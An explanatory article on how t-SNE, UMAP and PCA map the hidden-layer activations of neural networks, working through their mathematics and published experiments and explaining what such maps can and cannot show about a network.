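# Visualising the internal representations of neural networks with t-SNE and interactive tools, and how far people understand what they see

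## Why the inside of a neural network is hard to picture

A neural network is a computer program built from many small numerical units. A training procedure adjusts the units' settings until the program does some task well, such as naming a handwritten digit or continuing a sentence. Anyone who has the program can print out every number inside it, but the printout is close to useless because there are far too many numbers and few of them mean anything alone. Researchers therefore often collect the lists of numbers that a network computes for thousands of inputs, reduce each list to two coordinates, and plot one dot per input. The best-known methods for doing this reduction are t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, 2008) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection, 2018), which are both designed to keep each point's near neighbours close to it. Programmers have also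 built interactive tools that let a user zoom, search, and point at a dot to see which input it represents.

Visualisations of neural networks are popular, but it is less clear how much people learn about the networks from them. Assessing this requires a little vocabulary and geometry.

### From one image to a cloud of points

An image of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels wide and 28 high, can be written row by row as a list of 784 numbers, each giving the darkness of one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Mathematicians call such a list a vector and its length the number of dimensions. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, three fix a point in a room, and 784 fix a point in a space that nobody can draw. The distance between two points in that space is still calculated in the usual way, by squaring the differences between corresponding numbers, adding them up and taking the square root.

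The network processes the list in stages, called layers. A unit in the first layer multiplies each of the 784 numbers by a separate weight, adds up the products, and applies a fixed function that converts the sum to a number in a set range, such as 0 to 1. A layer of 100 units does this 100 times with different weights, so it turns 784 numbers into 100. Those 100 numbers are the layer's activation vector for that image. The next layer takes them as its input, and the last layer outputs ten numbers, one for each possible digit. The layers in between are called "hidden" only because their numbers are neither the input nor the answer.

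Given 10,000 images, the hidden layer produces 10,000 activation vectors, which can be viewed as a table of a million numbers or as a cloud of 10,000 points in 100-dimensional space. The network's representation of its inputs is the way it encodes many of them in these vectors. An observer can learn very little from a single point, but more from the arrangement of the cloud, which shows which images the layer encodes similarly.

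A word is not a list of numbers to begin with, so a language network assigns each word a vector, often a few hundred numbers long, and training adjusts it along with the rest of the network. This vector is called an embedding, and sentences and images can have embeddings too. Much of the literature also calls the finished two-dimensional picture an embedding, which causes confusion. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, call the picture a map, which is the better word.

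### Olah's case for drawing the cloud

Chris Olah (2014) argued in *Visualizing MNIST*, an essay on the standard collection of handwritten digits, that humans evolved to reason fluently in two and three dimensions and can perhaps manage four with effort. Machine learning routinely works in thousands, and Olah called reasoning about those spaces directly "just short of hopeless". People build tools for tasks they cannot do directly, he argued, and methods for turning long vectors into short ones already existed. He hoped that looking at what happens inside a network would help people understand it far better.

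Olah cites no experiment for the claim about human reasoning, though few people would dispute it. The weaker part of his argument is the step from looking to understanding, which he presented as a hope.

His follow-up essay, *Visualizing Representations* (2015), gives some evidence for it. Olah trained a small digit classifier with one hidden layer of 100 units and drew the digits twice, once from their raw pixels and once from their activation vectors. Different digits are mixed together in the pixel picture but mostly separate in the hidden-layer picture. He also mapped the vectors of a network that translated English into French by encoding each whole sentence as a single vector and generating the French from it. The sentences were grouped mostly by their first word. Olah had not expected this, and it would probably have been very hard to spot by scrolling through the numbers.

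The same essay explains why so many of these pictures are interactive. Unlike the axes of an ordinary chart, those of a t-SNE map have no meaning, so a bare scatterplot of word embeddings shows at best that the data are not random. Readers need a way to find out what a given dot is, and to get an overview without inspecting thousands of dots.

### Linear projection and PCA

Dimensionality reduction replaces long vectors with short ones, here usually with just two coordinates. The crudest method keeps two of the original coordinates and ignores the rest. Olah tried this with the digits, plotting the darkness of one pixel against that of another. A lucky choice of pixels separates many zeros from many nines, but none of the 306,936 possible pairs of the 784 pixels shows much about how the digits differ.

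Mixing the coordinates works better. A linear projection computes each map coordinate as a weighted sum of all the original ones, with the same weights for every point. A shadow, for example, flattens three dimensions to two, and turning the object changes the shadow's shape.

Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the two-dimensional projection in which the points spread out most. The method dates from the early twentieth century. The oldest two-dimensional PCA plot that de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues know of shows the shell measurements of 48 turtles (*Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, 2025). To make such a plot, PCA first subtracts the average vector from every point, which centres the data on zero. It then finds the direction along which the points have the greatest variance, meaning the average squared distance from the centre. Next, it finds the direction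 of greatest variance among those at right angles to the first. The plot shows each point's position along these two directions and leaves out the rest.

Suppose a layer has only three units and a researcher feeds it four inputs:

| Input | Activation vector | After centring | Position on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 7, 5) | (4, 2, 2) | (4.24, 2) |
| B | (7, 9, 1) | (2, 4, −2) | (4.24, −2) |
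| C | (1, 3, 5) | (−4, −2, 2) | (−4.24, 2) |
| D | (3, 1, 1) | (−2, −4, −2) | (−4.24, −2) |

The average vector is (5, 5, 3). The first two units mostly rise and fall together, so the direction of greatest variance runs diagonally between them, with a weight of 0.71 on each and zero on the third unit. The variance along this direction is 18. The next direction is the third unit, with a variance of 4. PCA drops the last direction, the difference between the first two units, which has a variance of 2. The map therefore keeps 22/24 of the total variance, about 92%.

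Inputs A and B are 4.9 apart in the full space but 4.0 apart on the map, because part of their difference lay in the dropped direction. The distance between A and D stays exactly 9.4. PCA can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so its typical error is to put points on top of each other when they are far apart in the full space.

This hardly matters with three units, but it does with hundreds. De Bodt and colleagues used a language model to turn each of 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia into a vector of 768 numbers, then ran PCA on the result. The best two directions held 6.6% of the variance. That is about 25 times what they would hold if the variance were spread evenly, so PCA did find something, but the plot was a blur. In their data on mouse brain cells, which they had already reduced to 50 dimensions, the best two directions held 49.1%. Because how much a PCA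 map leaves out depends on the data, it is worth printing the percentage next to the map.

### What two dimensions have to lose

Every method of drawing high-dimensional data on a flat page loses some information, though different methods lose different things. On a page, at most three points can all be equally far from one another, as the corners of an equilateral triangle are. In three dimensions, four points can, by forming a pyramid with all its edges equal. In general, n dimensions have room for n + 1 such points, so a layer of 100 units can hold 101 inputs that are all equally different from one another.

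If four inputs that are each 1 apart from the others in a layer are drawn as the corners of a square, the square with the smallest total squared error has sides of 0.85, which are too short, and diagonals of 1.21, which are too long. The drawing makes inputs at opposite corners look less alike than those along a side, although all four are equally far apart in the layer.

Van der Maaten and Hinton point out that 11 points can all be the same distance from one another in ten dimensions, but not in two. They chose ten because about ten numbers, such as how far the digit leans, would roughly cover the ways in which handwritten digits vary. A random list of 784 pixel values looks like static, and real digits fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. It therefore makes sense to compress images of digits, although ten dimensions is still many more than the two on a map.

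A second difficulty is that random points in many dimensions can almost all be nearly the same distance apart. Suppose two points are drawn at random from a Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution, with a variance of 1 in each coordinate. In 2 dimensions they are on average about 1.8 apart, with a spread (standard deviation) of 0.9, so some pairs nearly touch and others are far apart. In 100 dimensions the average is about 14.1, but the spread is still only about 1. The squared distance is a sum of one term per coordinate, each with an average of 2, so in n dimensions the distance grows roughly like √(2n). The spread stays near 1 because large and small terms increasingly cancel.

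The effect is weaker in real data, because their coordinates vary together, but it is still present. Olah measured distances of 4.53 between two similar digit images and 12.0 between two very different ones, a ratio of less than three. The distances between the Wikipedia paragraphs were so alike that multidimensional scaling, which tries to reproduce every distance at once, gave de Bodt and colleagues an even less useful picture than PCA did.

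Designers of a method therefore have to decide which structure to preserve. Local structure is which points are each other's near neighbours. Global structure covers the distances between far-apart points and groups, and how densely each group is packed. De Bodt and colleagues scored six methods on four datasets. Their local measure was the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours that remain among its ten nearest on the map, and their global measure was the correlation between original distances and map distances. t-SNE scored best on the local measure, while PCA and multidimensional scaling scored best on the global one.

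The t-SNE and UMAP maps of the mouse cells separate them into about a dozen distinct families but don't show how the families are related. The PCA map shows the three major classes of cell but blurs the families. Neither kind of map is exactly wrong, but a person who saw only one would miss the structure that the other shows.

### Three questions to keep apart

A map of a hidden layer may show a separate cluster of dots in one corner. The map is faithful if those inputs really do lie close together in the layer and apart from the others. But a viewer may misread a faithful map, and a viewer who reads it correctly may still not understand the network any better. People tend to treat faithfulness, correct reading and understanding as the same thing.

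Biologists use the same methods on measurements of single cells, and they have argued publicly about how faithful the maps are. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that going from hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably distorts the data badly, and that the maps do more harm than good when researchers use them to explore. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that Chari and Pachter measured the wrong thing. They accept that t-SNE and UMAP do not preserve distances, but argue that the maps still carry real biological information when judged on neighbourhoods and classes. De Bodt and colleagues, who include Kobak and Leland McInnes, the first author of the UMAP paper, lean towards the defence. Both sides agree that the maps lose distances, so a map can be faithful to neighbours while badly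 misrepresenting the gaps between groups. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) lists further distortions, including hiding differences in density and suggesting gradual paths that do not exist in the data.

Whether people read a t-SNE map correctly is a question about people, which better mathematics cannot settle. People see nearby points as similar and a gap as a real division. But the width of a gap between two clusters on a t-SNE map is no guide to their true distance, so a careful reader has to ignore a conspicuous feature of the picture. De Bodt and colleagues concede that a misleading visual impression is hard to shake off, and that studies of how people use these maps are rather rare.

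Understanding the network is harder still. Some of what a map shows is about the inputs. When Olah mapped Wikipedia articles, sport took up a huge area because every athlete, team and season tends to have its own article. That is a useful fact about Wikipedia, but it explains little about the network. The translation map did reveal something about the network, that the first word dominated, but it didn't explain why. Olah guessed that the network might have been about to output the first French word, or that the first word might be the hardest to translate, since earlier words can help with later ones. The map fits both guesses, so choosing between them would mean going back to the network, for instance by taking the vectors a few words later and checking whether the sentences now group by the word due next.

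## How t-SNE and UMAP map handwritten digits

Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008, and one of their main examples was MNIST, the collection of digit images that Olah later visualised. They modified stochastic neighbour embedding (SNE), which Hinton and Sam Roweis had published a few years earlier. Both methods convert the distances between the original vectors into probabilities, do the same for the distances between dots on the map, and then move the dots until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible. SNE tended to crowd the dots into the middle of the map, and most of the changes in t-SNE address that problem.

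### Neighbour probabilities and perplexity

The calculation begins with a single point, i, and gives every other point a weight that shrinks with its distance d from i. The weight follows a Gaussian curve, exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ, the bandwidth, sets how quickly it shrinks. Dividing each weight by the total turns the weights into probabilities:

p(j|i) = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i,k)² / 2σᵢ²)

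The sum runs over every point k except i. The result is the probability of drawing j when choosing one neighbour of i at random in proportion to the weights.

Each point has its own bandwidth, because a value that suits a dense region would leave a point in a sparse region with hardly any neighbours. Nobody sets thousands of bandwidths by hand. The user chooses one number, the perplexity, and the program searches for the bandwidth that gives each point that perplexity. The definition is

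perplexity = 2^H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

H is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. A point that divides its probability equally among k neighbours has a perplexity of exactly k. With unequal shares, perplexity can fall between whole numbers, which is why van der Maaten and Hinton describe it as a smooth measure of the effective number of neighbours.

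Take a point with only two neighbours, at squared distances of 1 and 16, and a chosen perplexity of 1.5. The program tries a bandwidth, calculates the perplexity, and adjusts:

| Bandwidth σ | Weights | Probabilities | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 and 0.0003 | 0.999 and 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.97 and 0.61 | 0.62 and 0.38 | 1.95 |
| 2.03 | 0.89 and 0.14 | 0.86 and 0.14 | 1.50 |

A bandwidth of 1 is too narrow, because the further neighbour has a probability of almost zero, and 4 is too wide. The search ends at about 2.03, where the nearer neighbour has a probability of 0.86 and the further one 0.14.

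If both neighbours had been twice as far away, the search would have arrived at about 4.07 and the probabilities would have been the same. The program therefore discards almost all information about how tightly a region is packed, which is one reason the size of a cluster on a t-SNE map is a poor guide to its real spread.

The probabilities are also lopsided. An isolated point may give most of its probability to the nearest member of a dense group, while that member has closer neighbours and gives almost nothing back. t-SNE averages the two directions:

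p(i,j) = [p(j|i) + p(i|j)] / 2n

Here n is the number of points, and dividing by it makes the values for all pairs add up to 1. With 6,000 digits, probabilities of 0.86 in one direction and 0.02 in the other give 0.88/12,000, or about 0.00007. Averaging also gives even an outlier enough weight in the calculation to fix its place on the map.

### The crowding problem

SNE also used a Gaussian on the map, with similarity exp(−d²). This causes a problem when the data has many more dimensions than the map. Suppose 1,024 points evenly fill a ten-dimensional ball around point i. Volume grows with the tenth power of the radius, so on average only one of them lies within half the radius. In a flat disc, 256 of them would. If a map shows the nearest neighbours at the right distance, it has far too little area for all the points at moderate distances, and most of them have to go much too far away.

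In SNE each of these misplaced dots pulls slightly on i. Together, thousands of these pulls squeeze the dots into the centre and close the gaps between natural clusters. Van der Maaten and Hinton call this the crowding problem. A 2007 variant of SNE added a slight repulsion between all dots. This helped, but if two halves of a cluster drifted apart early on, no force pulled them back together.

t-SNE changes the curve instead. Its similarity on the map is 1/(1 + d²), a form of Student's t-distribution, which supplies the "t" in the name. Statisticians call such a curve heavy-tailed because it falls slowly at long distances. The table gives the map distance that corresponds to a given similarity under each curve.

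| Similarity | Distance in SNE, exp(−d²) | Distance in t-SNE, 1/(1 + d²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.52 | 3.00 |
| 0.01 | 2.15 | 9.95 |

Close neighbours hardly move, but moderately similar points can sit two to five times further out without any mismatch, so they stop pulling inwards. In the worked example, if the near neighbour sits 0.5 away on the map, the other neighbour must sit 1.4 away under SNE and 2.6 away under t-SNE to reproduce the ratio of 0.86 to 0.14. The extra distance opens gaps between clusters, so the width of a gap partly reflects the choice of curve.

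As with the original distances, the similarities have to add up to 1 over all pairs:

q(i,j) = [1 + d(i,j)²]⁻¹ / Σ [1 + d(k,l)²]⁻¹

### Moving the dots

The program now has a target value p and a current value q for every pair, and it measures the total mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

C = Σ p(i,j) log [p(i,j) / q(i,j)]

C is zero when the two sets are identical, and it rises much more for some errors than for others. Consider a point with two neighbours, each with half of its probability, and one non-neighbour with practically none. If a map places all three equally close to the point, each has a q value of one third and C is 0.41. If the map keeps the non-neighbour away but also moves one neighbour so far out that its share falls to 1%, C is 1.61. Separating neighbours raises C more than bringing non-neighbours together, so the finished map mainly preserves local structure.

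To reduce C, the program calculates which way each dot should move. For a dot at position yᵢ, the slope of C is

4 Σⱼ [p(i,j) − q(i,j)] (yᵢ − yⱼ) / [1 + d(i,j)²]

and the dot takes a small step in the opposite direction. This is gradient descent. If p is larger than q, the pair is too far apart on the map and the step brings the two dots closer. If q is larger, the step separates them. Van der Maaten and Hinton compare the arrangement to a set of springs, one for each pair.

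The sum also splits into two parts, as *How t-SNE works*, the guide to the openTSNE software library, explains. One part contains p and pulls true neighbours together, while the other contains only q and pushes all the dots apart. The map settles where the two balance. The split also speeds up the calculation. Because p is nearly zero beyond a point's closest neighbours, programs can limit the pull to a number of nearest neighbours about three times the perplexity. For the push, they can replace a distant group of dots with its centre. The original program compared all pairs and became impractical above roughly 10,000 points. Modern versions handle tens of millions, according to de Bodt and colleagues.

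In the 2008 experiments, the dots started at random positions in a tiny clump and moved in 1,000 steps. For the first 50 steps, the program multiplied every p by 4, which is called early exaggeration. The q values still had to add up to 1, so they were all too small to match the enlarged p values, and the quickest way to reduce the mismatch was to pull the strongest neighbours into tight clusters. This left a lot of empty space for whole clusters to move past one another to better positions. According to openTSNE, a typical run has 250 exaggerated steps and then 750 normal ones, and without the exaggerated steps a large cluster may break into pieces scattered across the map.

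t-SNE isn't guaranteed to find the best possible map, because C has many local minima, arrangements that no small movement of the points improves. Different random starts can end in different minima. Van der Maaten and Hinton admitted this but argued that the quality varied little from run to run. However, two maps of equal quality can arrange the same clusters quite differently.

### The digit map of 2008

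For the MNIST map, van der Maaten and Hinton picked 6,000 images at random, used PCA to reduce each image's 784 pixels to 30 numbers, and ran t-SNE with a perplexity of 40. They used the labels only to colour the dots, not to position them.

They compared t-SNE with three other methods on the same digits. Sammon mapping is a kind of multidimensional scaling that gives more weight to small distances. It produced a ball in which only the zeros, ones and sevens were somewhat separated from the rest. Isomap measures distance along chains of neighbours, and locally linear embedding reconstructs each point from the points around it. In both maps the digits overlapped heavily. t-SNE separated the ten digits almost completely, and most of the digits it placed in the wrong cluster were distorted ones that people would also find hard to read.

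A second version calculated the neighbour probabilities from all 60,000 training images and displayed 6,000 of the images. Sevens written with a crossbar formed their own small cluster. Within their clusters, the map arranged ones by slant and twos by how loopy they were. The images had no labels for slant or loops, so this arrangement reflected real variation in the handwriting.

Most of this evidence came from looking at coloured scatterplots, and Van der Maaten and Hinton ran Isomap and locally linear embedding with only one setting each, 12 neighbours. They also reported one numerical test, in which they gave each digit the label of its nearest neighbour and counted the errors. The error rate was 5.75% with the original 784 pixels and 5.13% with the two map coordinates. It is surprising that the map did better, but the comparison slightly favours it because its layout had already used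 all 60,000 images, including the pixels of the test digits. The result shows that a digit's neighbours on the map are usually the same digit, but it doesn't test the arrangement of the clusters.

The clusters also depend on the distances between images, which may not match the similarities people care about. In a map of 400 photographs of 40 people, some people's ten photographs split into two groups because they had turned their head or put on glasses. Van der Maaten and Hinton noted that it was unclear whether those ten photographs formed a natural group when compared by pixel distance.

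### How UMAP differs

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) derived UMAP from topology and category theory, and advised readers without that background to skip the derivation. UMAP's calculation looks a lot like t-SNE's.

UMAP first links each point to its k nearest neighbours. A link to a neighbour at distance d has the weight exp[−(d − ρ)/σ], where ρ is the distance to the point's nearest neighbour and σ is again a bandwidth specific to that point. The nearest neighbour always has a weight of 1, however far away it is. For the point in the worked example, with neighbours at distances 1 and 4, the second weight is exp(−3/σ). Adding the same amount to all of a point's distances therefore doesn't change the weights, and t-SNE is similarly unaffected by adding the same amount to all of a point's squared distances.

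UMAP gives the link between two points a weight in each direction, a and b, and combines them as a + b − ab. Weights of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.92, whereas their average would be 0.55, so a strong link in one direction is enough to make the combined link strong. On the map, the similarity between two dots a distance d apart follows a curve close to 1/(1 + d²). The user can adjust this curve to pack the dots more or less tightly.

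The loss, the quantity the program tries to reduce, is also different. If v is the weight of a pair in the original data and w its similarity on the map, the cross-entropy is

Σ { v log (v/w) + (1 − v) log [(1 − v)/(1 − w)] }

The first term pulls linked pairs together and the second pushes unlinked pairs apart. t-SNE doesn't need the second term, because its q values have to add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others. To make them add up to 1, t-SNE divides by a total taken over every pair of dots, which changes at every step. UMAP has no such total, so its program can take one link, pull the two ends together, push one end away from a handful of randomly chosen dots, and move on to the next link. For 60,000 digits there are about 1.8 billion pairs, but with 15 neighbours each there are at most 900,000 links.

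These differences in formula matter less than the balance between attraction and repulsion, and the exact choice of link weights has little effect. De Bodt and colleagues explain that both methods lie on one spectrum from strong attraction to strong repulsion, and that UMAP's stronger attraction makes its clusters more compact. In their maps of Simple English Wikipedia paragraphs, UMAP separated the large topics more clearly, while t-SNE brought out small ones, such as individual countries. A tight, well-separated cluster on a UMAP map is therefore partly a product of the method, and does not by itself show that the network or dataset is better organised than one with a looser t-SNE cluster.

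t-SNE and UMAP both separate the digits in MNIST. *Parametric UMAP embeddings for representation and semi-supervised learning* (2020) gives UMAP's digit clusters as an example of structure that methods such as multidimensional scaling lose.

### The starting layout and current settings

McInnes and colleagues wrote that UMAP "arguably preserves more of the global structure" than t-SNE, and many users took this as a reason to switch. Later experiments showed that most of the advantage came from the dots' starting positions.

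t-SNE traditionally started from random positions. UMAP by default starts from Laplacian eigenmaps, a layout that linear algebra can calculate directly from the neighbour links and that already places linked regions near each other. Dmitry Kobak and George Linderman swapped the starts in 2021. As *Statistical embedding* (2021) recounts, UMAP with a random start preserved global structure as badly as t-SNE with a random start, and t-SNE did as well as UMAP once it started from PCA.

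*ActUp* (2023) describes a similar result for 10,000 points on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. A good map should unroll the sheet, but neither method did so without the Laplacian start. *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation. The Laplacian layout is already close to the solution of a simplified version of UMAP's problem, and the later steps, which act on one link at a time, refine it locally. These steps can preserve a good large-scale arrangement but can't recover one from a random start.

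There is less agreement on which starting layout is best. PCA is quick and gives the same result every time. However, in the examples in *Generalizable Spectral Embedding with an Application to UMAP* (2025), UMAP preserved the global structure when it started from a layout based on neighbour links, but lost it and even split single clusters when it started from PCA. These examples may make PCA look worse than it usually is, because they are artificial shapes with a known answer and the paper proposes a new method that relies on layouts based on neighbour links. PCA is a sensible default for most data, but it can fail where the points lie on a strongly curved surface.

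In 2023, the journal Computo republished van der Maaten and Hinton's 2008 paper with new code. The code starts t-SNE from PCA, although the text still describes a random start.

Much of the current advice on other settings comes from single-cell biology:

- **Learning rate.** This number scales the size of each step. The old default of 200 is too small for large datasets and can leave clusters in fragments. The usual advice is to divide the number of points by 12 whenever that gives more than 200, which means 500 for 6,000 digits and 5,000 for 60,000.
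- **Perplexity.** About 30 is a normal starting value. To keep related clusters together in a dataset of moderate size, a user can combine it with a second, larger perplexity of about 1% of the number of points.
- **Exaggeration.** With hundreds of thousands of points or more, clusters swell until they touch. Keeping a mild exaggeration of about 4 throughout the run restores the gaps, and makes the result look more like UMAP.

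A larger perplexity blurs fine detail. It can also pull a small, isolated group into the middle of the map, because the group has too few members to supply all the neighbours each point needs, so the rest come from outside the group. PCA doesn't necessarily prevent this, since a small group adds little to the total variance.

Van der Maaten and Hinton described t-SNE's results as fairly robust for perplexities between 5 and 50, but *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (2020) warns that t-SNE can be very sensitive to perplexity and can create spurious clusters. The effect depends on the data, so users should compare maps at several perplexities before believing a cluster. De Bodt and colleagues recommend that users first decide whether they are looking for fine clusters, large groups or gradual change, and then choose a method accordingly.

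### From pixels to hidden layers

The maps so far were made from the digits' pixels, so they describe only the images. Van der Maaten and Hinton also suggested running t-SNE on vectors from a neural network, since a network may encode complicated variation more simply than pixels do. Researchers soon did so, mostly for illustration. In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (2016), Rauber, Fadel and colleagues systematically studied what such maps could show.

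They used three collections of small images, each with ten classes: MNIST, SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). For each collection they trained two networks, both tiny by today's standards. One had four hidden layers of 1,000 units, with every unit connected to all units in the previous layer. The other was a convolutional network, whose early units each take input from a small window of the image and share their weights across all windows.

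Rauber and colleagues fed each network 2,000 test images, collected the activation vectors from a hidden layer, and mapped them with t-SNE at its default settings. They scored each map by its neighbourhood hit, which is the share of a dot's six nearest neighbours that have the same label as the dot, averaged over all dots. With ten equally common classes, a random scatter would score about 10%.

| Images | Vectors on the map | Neighbourhood hit |
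|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Raw pixels | 89.1% |
| MNIST | Fully connected network, last hidden layer, before training | 83.8% |
| MNIST | The same layer after training | 98.4% |
| SVHN | Fully connected network, last hidden layer, before training | 20.9% |
| SVHN | Fully connected network, first hidden layer, after training | 52.8% |
| SVHN | Fully connected network, last hidden layer, after training | 67.0% |
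| SVHN | Convolutional network, last hidden layer, after training | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network, last hidden layer, after training | 53.4% |

The second row surprised Rauber and colleagues because the map of a network with random weights was nearly as orderly as the map of the pixels. They had expected random weights to scramble the digits. Random weights distort distances without destroying them, so digits that look alike still produce similar activations. Neat clusters in a hidden layer therefore don't prove that the network has learned anything. The evidence for learning is the rise from 83.8% to 98.4%, and anyone who publishes such a map should include one of the untrained network for comparison.

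Training made a much bigger difference on the house numbers, where pixels are a poorer guide to the digit. The separation also improved from the first hidden layer to the last, which people had often assumed without checking.

The score compares the map with the labels, and does not measure whether each dot has the same neighbours on the map as in the layer. Rauber and colleagues advised users to measure this separately and to discard any region of a map that fails, since a different random start may add or remove a stray dot. They also warned that poor separation on the map doesn't mean the classes are hard to separate. The convolutional network classified about 79% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly although its map scored only 53.4%, so the full layer held distinctions that two dimensions could not show.

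### Two clusters for every house number

In the maps of house numbers, each digit appeared after training as two clusters instead of one. Rauber and colleagues pointed at individual dots to see the images behind them, and found that one cluster contained dark digits on a light background and the other light digits on a dark background. They knew of no earlier report of this pattern, although hundreds of publications had used the dataset.

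They then tested whether the split affected accuracy. If the networks were separating images by a feature unrelated to which digit they showed, removing that feature should improve accuracy. They blurred each image slightly, converted it to grey, and applied a filter that keeps only the edges, which look the same whichever side is darker. They then retrained both networks on the filtered images. The fully connected network's accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points, or 1,030 more test images classified correctly, and the convolutional network's rose by 0.65 points, or 169 more images. The double clusters disappeared from the new maps.

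This is a much better argument than a scatterplot alone, because the map led to a prediction that could have failed. It is not conclusive, since the filter also removes colour and shading, which may account for some of the gain. Other researchers already knew that a different contrast correction sometimes helped on this dataset, but they had not attributed this to the two kinds of background.

The maps also helped find individual errors. An MNIST 3 that sat beside the fives looked like a 5, and the network had classified it as one. The convolutional network misclassified only two of the 2,000 house numbers that Rauber and colleagues mapped from its training set, and one of them had the wrong label.

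Their comparison of successive layers needs more caution. They mapped the four hidden layers of the MNIST network, found that the clusters stayed in much the same places, and inferred that the later layers mainly refine the first layer's output. But to make the four maps comparable, they started each one from a map of the first layer. Because a map keeps much of its starting layout, this partly explains why the clusters stayed in place. Their finding that few digits moved between clusters is more reliable.

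### Neighbours without the computation

A faithful map of a hidden layer shows which inputs have similar activation vectors in that layer. With the house numbers, a light 3 and a dark 3 had quite different activation vectors, although the network usually gave the same answer for both.

The map doesn't show which calculation produced those neighbours, because t-SNE's neighbour probabilities depend only on the distances between activation vectors. Rotating the whole cloud of points in the layer's 512-dimensional space would leave every distance unchanged, so from the same starting layout the program would draw the same map. But almost every unit would hold different numbers, and the output layer would need different weights to give the same answers. The same map is therefore compatible with infinitely many ways of distributing the calculation across the units.

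Rauber and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a second kind of map, in which each dot is a unit and units lie close together if their activations rise and fall together across the images. The units that best distinguished eights from other MNIST digits were scattered across the map before training but lay side by side afterwards. For the house numbers, they coloured the map of images by the activation of unit 460 and found that it was most active for threes on a light background. They concluded that this unit was responsible for detecting them.

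That goes further than the evidence, because a unit can be active for light-background threes without affecting the answer. For instance, the output layer may give it a small weight, or other units may carry the same information. Testing this would require switching unit 460 off and checking whether the network still recognised those threes, which Rauber and colleagues did not report doing.

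## What t-SNE does to artificial data with a known answer

Van der Maaten and Hinton could use the labels to check whether the digits on their map sat beside other examples of the same digit. Nobody knows how the digits are arranged in 784 dimensions, so they could not check whether the map accurately showed the clusters' sizes, shapes and the gaps between them. That requires data whose layout the researcher already knows.

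In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, an interactive article in the online journal Distill, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) made about ten small datasets of this kind and ran t-SNE on them, mostly at several perplexities. Several of the datasets had only two dimensions, so an ordinary scatterplot would show them perfectly. The errors in the t-SNE maps of these datasets therefore cannot come from reducing the number of dimensions.

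### Two clusters at five perplexities

The first dataset was two well-separated clusters in a plane. Wattenberg and colleagues mapped it at five perplexities from 2 to 100 and ran each map for 5,000 steps. At perplexities from 5 to 50, the range that van der Maaten and Hinton had called typical, every map shows two clusters, although their shapes vary a lot. At perplexity 2, small local variations dominate the picture, and at 100 the two clusters merge.

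The merger comes from setting perplexity higher than the data allow. In a dataset of 100 points, perplexity can't exceed 99, and it reaches 99 only when a point gives every other point the same probability. The probabilities then contain no information about distance. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, prove that the best map in that case puts all the dots in one place, though real programs may behave in other unexpected ways. Wattenberg and colleagues added a correction about this setting after van der Maaten pointed out the problem.

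They also stopped some runs early, after 10, 20, 60 and 120 steps, and got clusters that looked like lines or single points. The number of steps a map needs depends on the data, so it is safest to continue until the dots stop moving.

### Why a wide cluster and a narrow one look the same size

In the next test, one of the two clusters was ten times as spread out as the other, but t-SNE drew them at about the same size.

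This follows from how t-SNE chooses bandwidths. For example, a point in the narrow cluster might have neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 3, and one in the wide cluster might have neighbours at 10, 20 and 30.

| Distances to neighbours | Bandwidth | Neighbour probabilities | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.49, 0.33, 0.18 | 2.79 |
| 10, 20, 30 | 2 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 0.49, 0.33, 0.18 | 2.79 |

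To reach a perplexity of 2.79 for both points, t-SNE must use a bandwidth ten times as wide for the second point. The probabilities depend only on the ratio of distance to bandwidth, so both points get the same probabilities and the map can't show the difference in spread.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that multiplying a whole dataset by a constant leaves t-SNE's output unchanged. In the test, the scale of each individual cluster similarly had little effect on its size on the map, because most of a point's neighbours were in its own cluster. Wattenberg and colleagues call this evening-out of density a predictable result of t-SNE's design. On a map of a hidden layer, a class whose activation vectors are almost identical may therefore take up as much area as one whose vectors vary widely.

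UMAP also gives each point its own bandwidth and has the same problem. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes a test with two clusters of 500 points, one again ten times as spread out as the other. UMAP drew them with similar sizes and densities. The paper's software uses the original data to estimate how much the map has stretched or shrunk the area around each dot, and draws the result as an ellipse. The ellipses were smaller in the wide cluster, which correctly indicated that the map had compressed it. When the user pointed at a cluster, the software adjusted the nearby dots and restored part of the difference in spread.

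### Gaps between clusters

To test how t-SNE shows distances between clusters, Wattenberg and colleagues put three clusters of 50 points in a row, with the second gap five times as wide as the first. Only a perplexity of 50 showed the whole arrangement well. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried did.

A perplexity of 50 was the right choice because of the size of the clusters. A point in a cluster of 50 shares it with 49 other points, so its own cluster can supply a perplexity of at most 49. To reach 50, the program has to widen the bandwidth until some of the probability falls on another cluster, and the probabilities then begin to reflect how far away that cluster is. In a cluster of 200, a point can reach a perplexity of 100 from its own cluster alone. The other clusters get almost no probability whether they are near or far, so the probabilities contain very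 little information about the distances between clusters.

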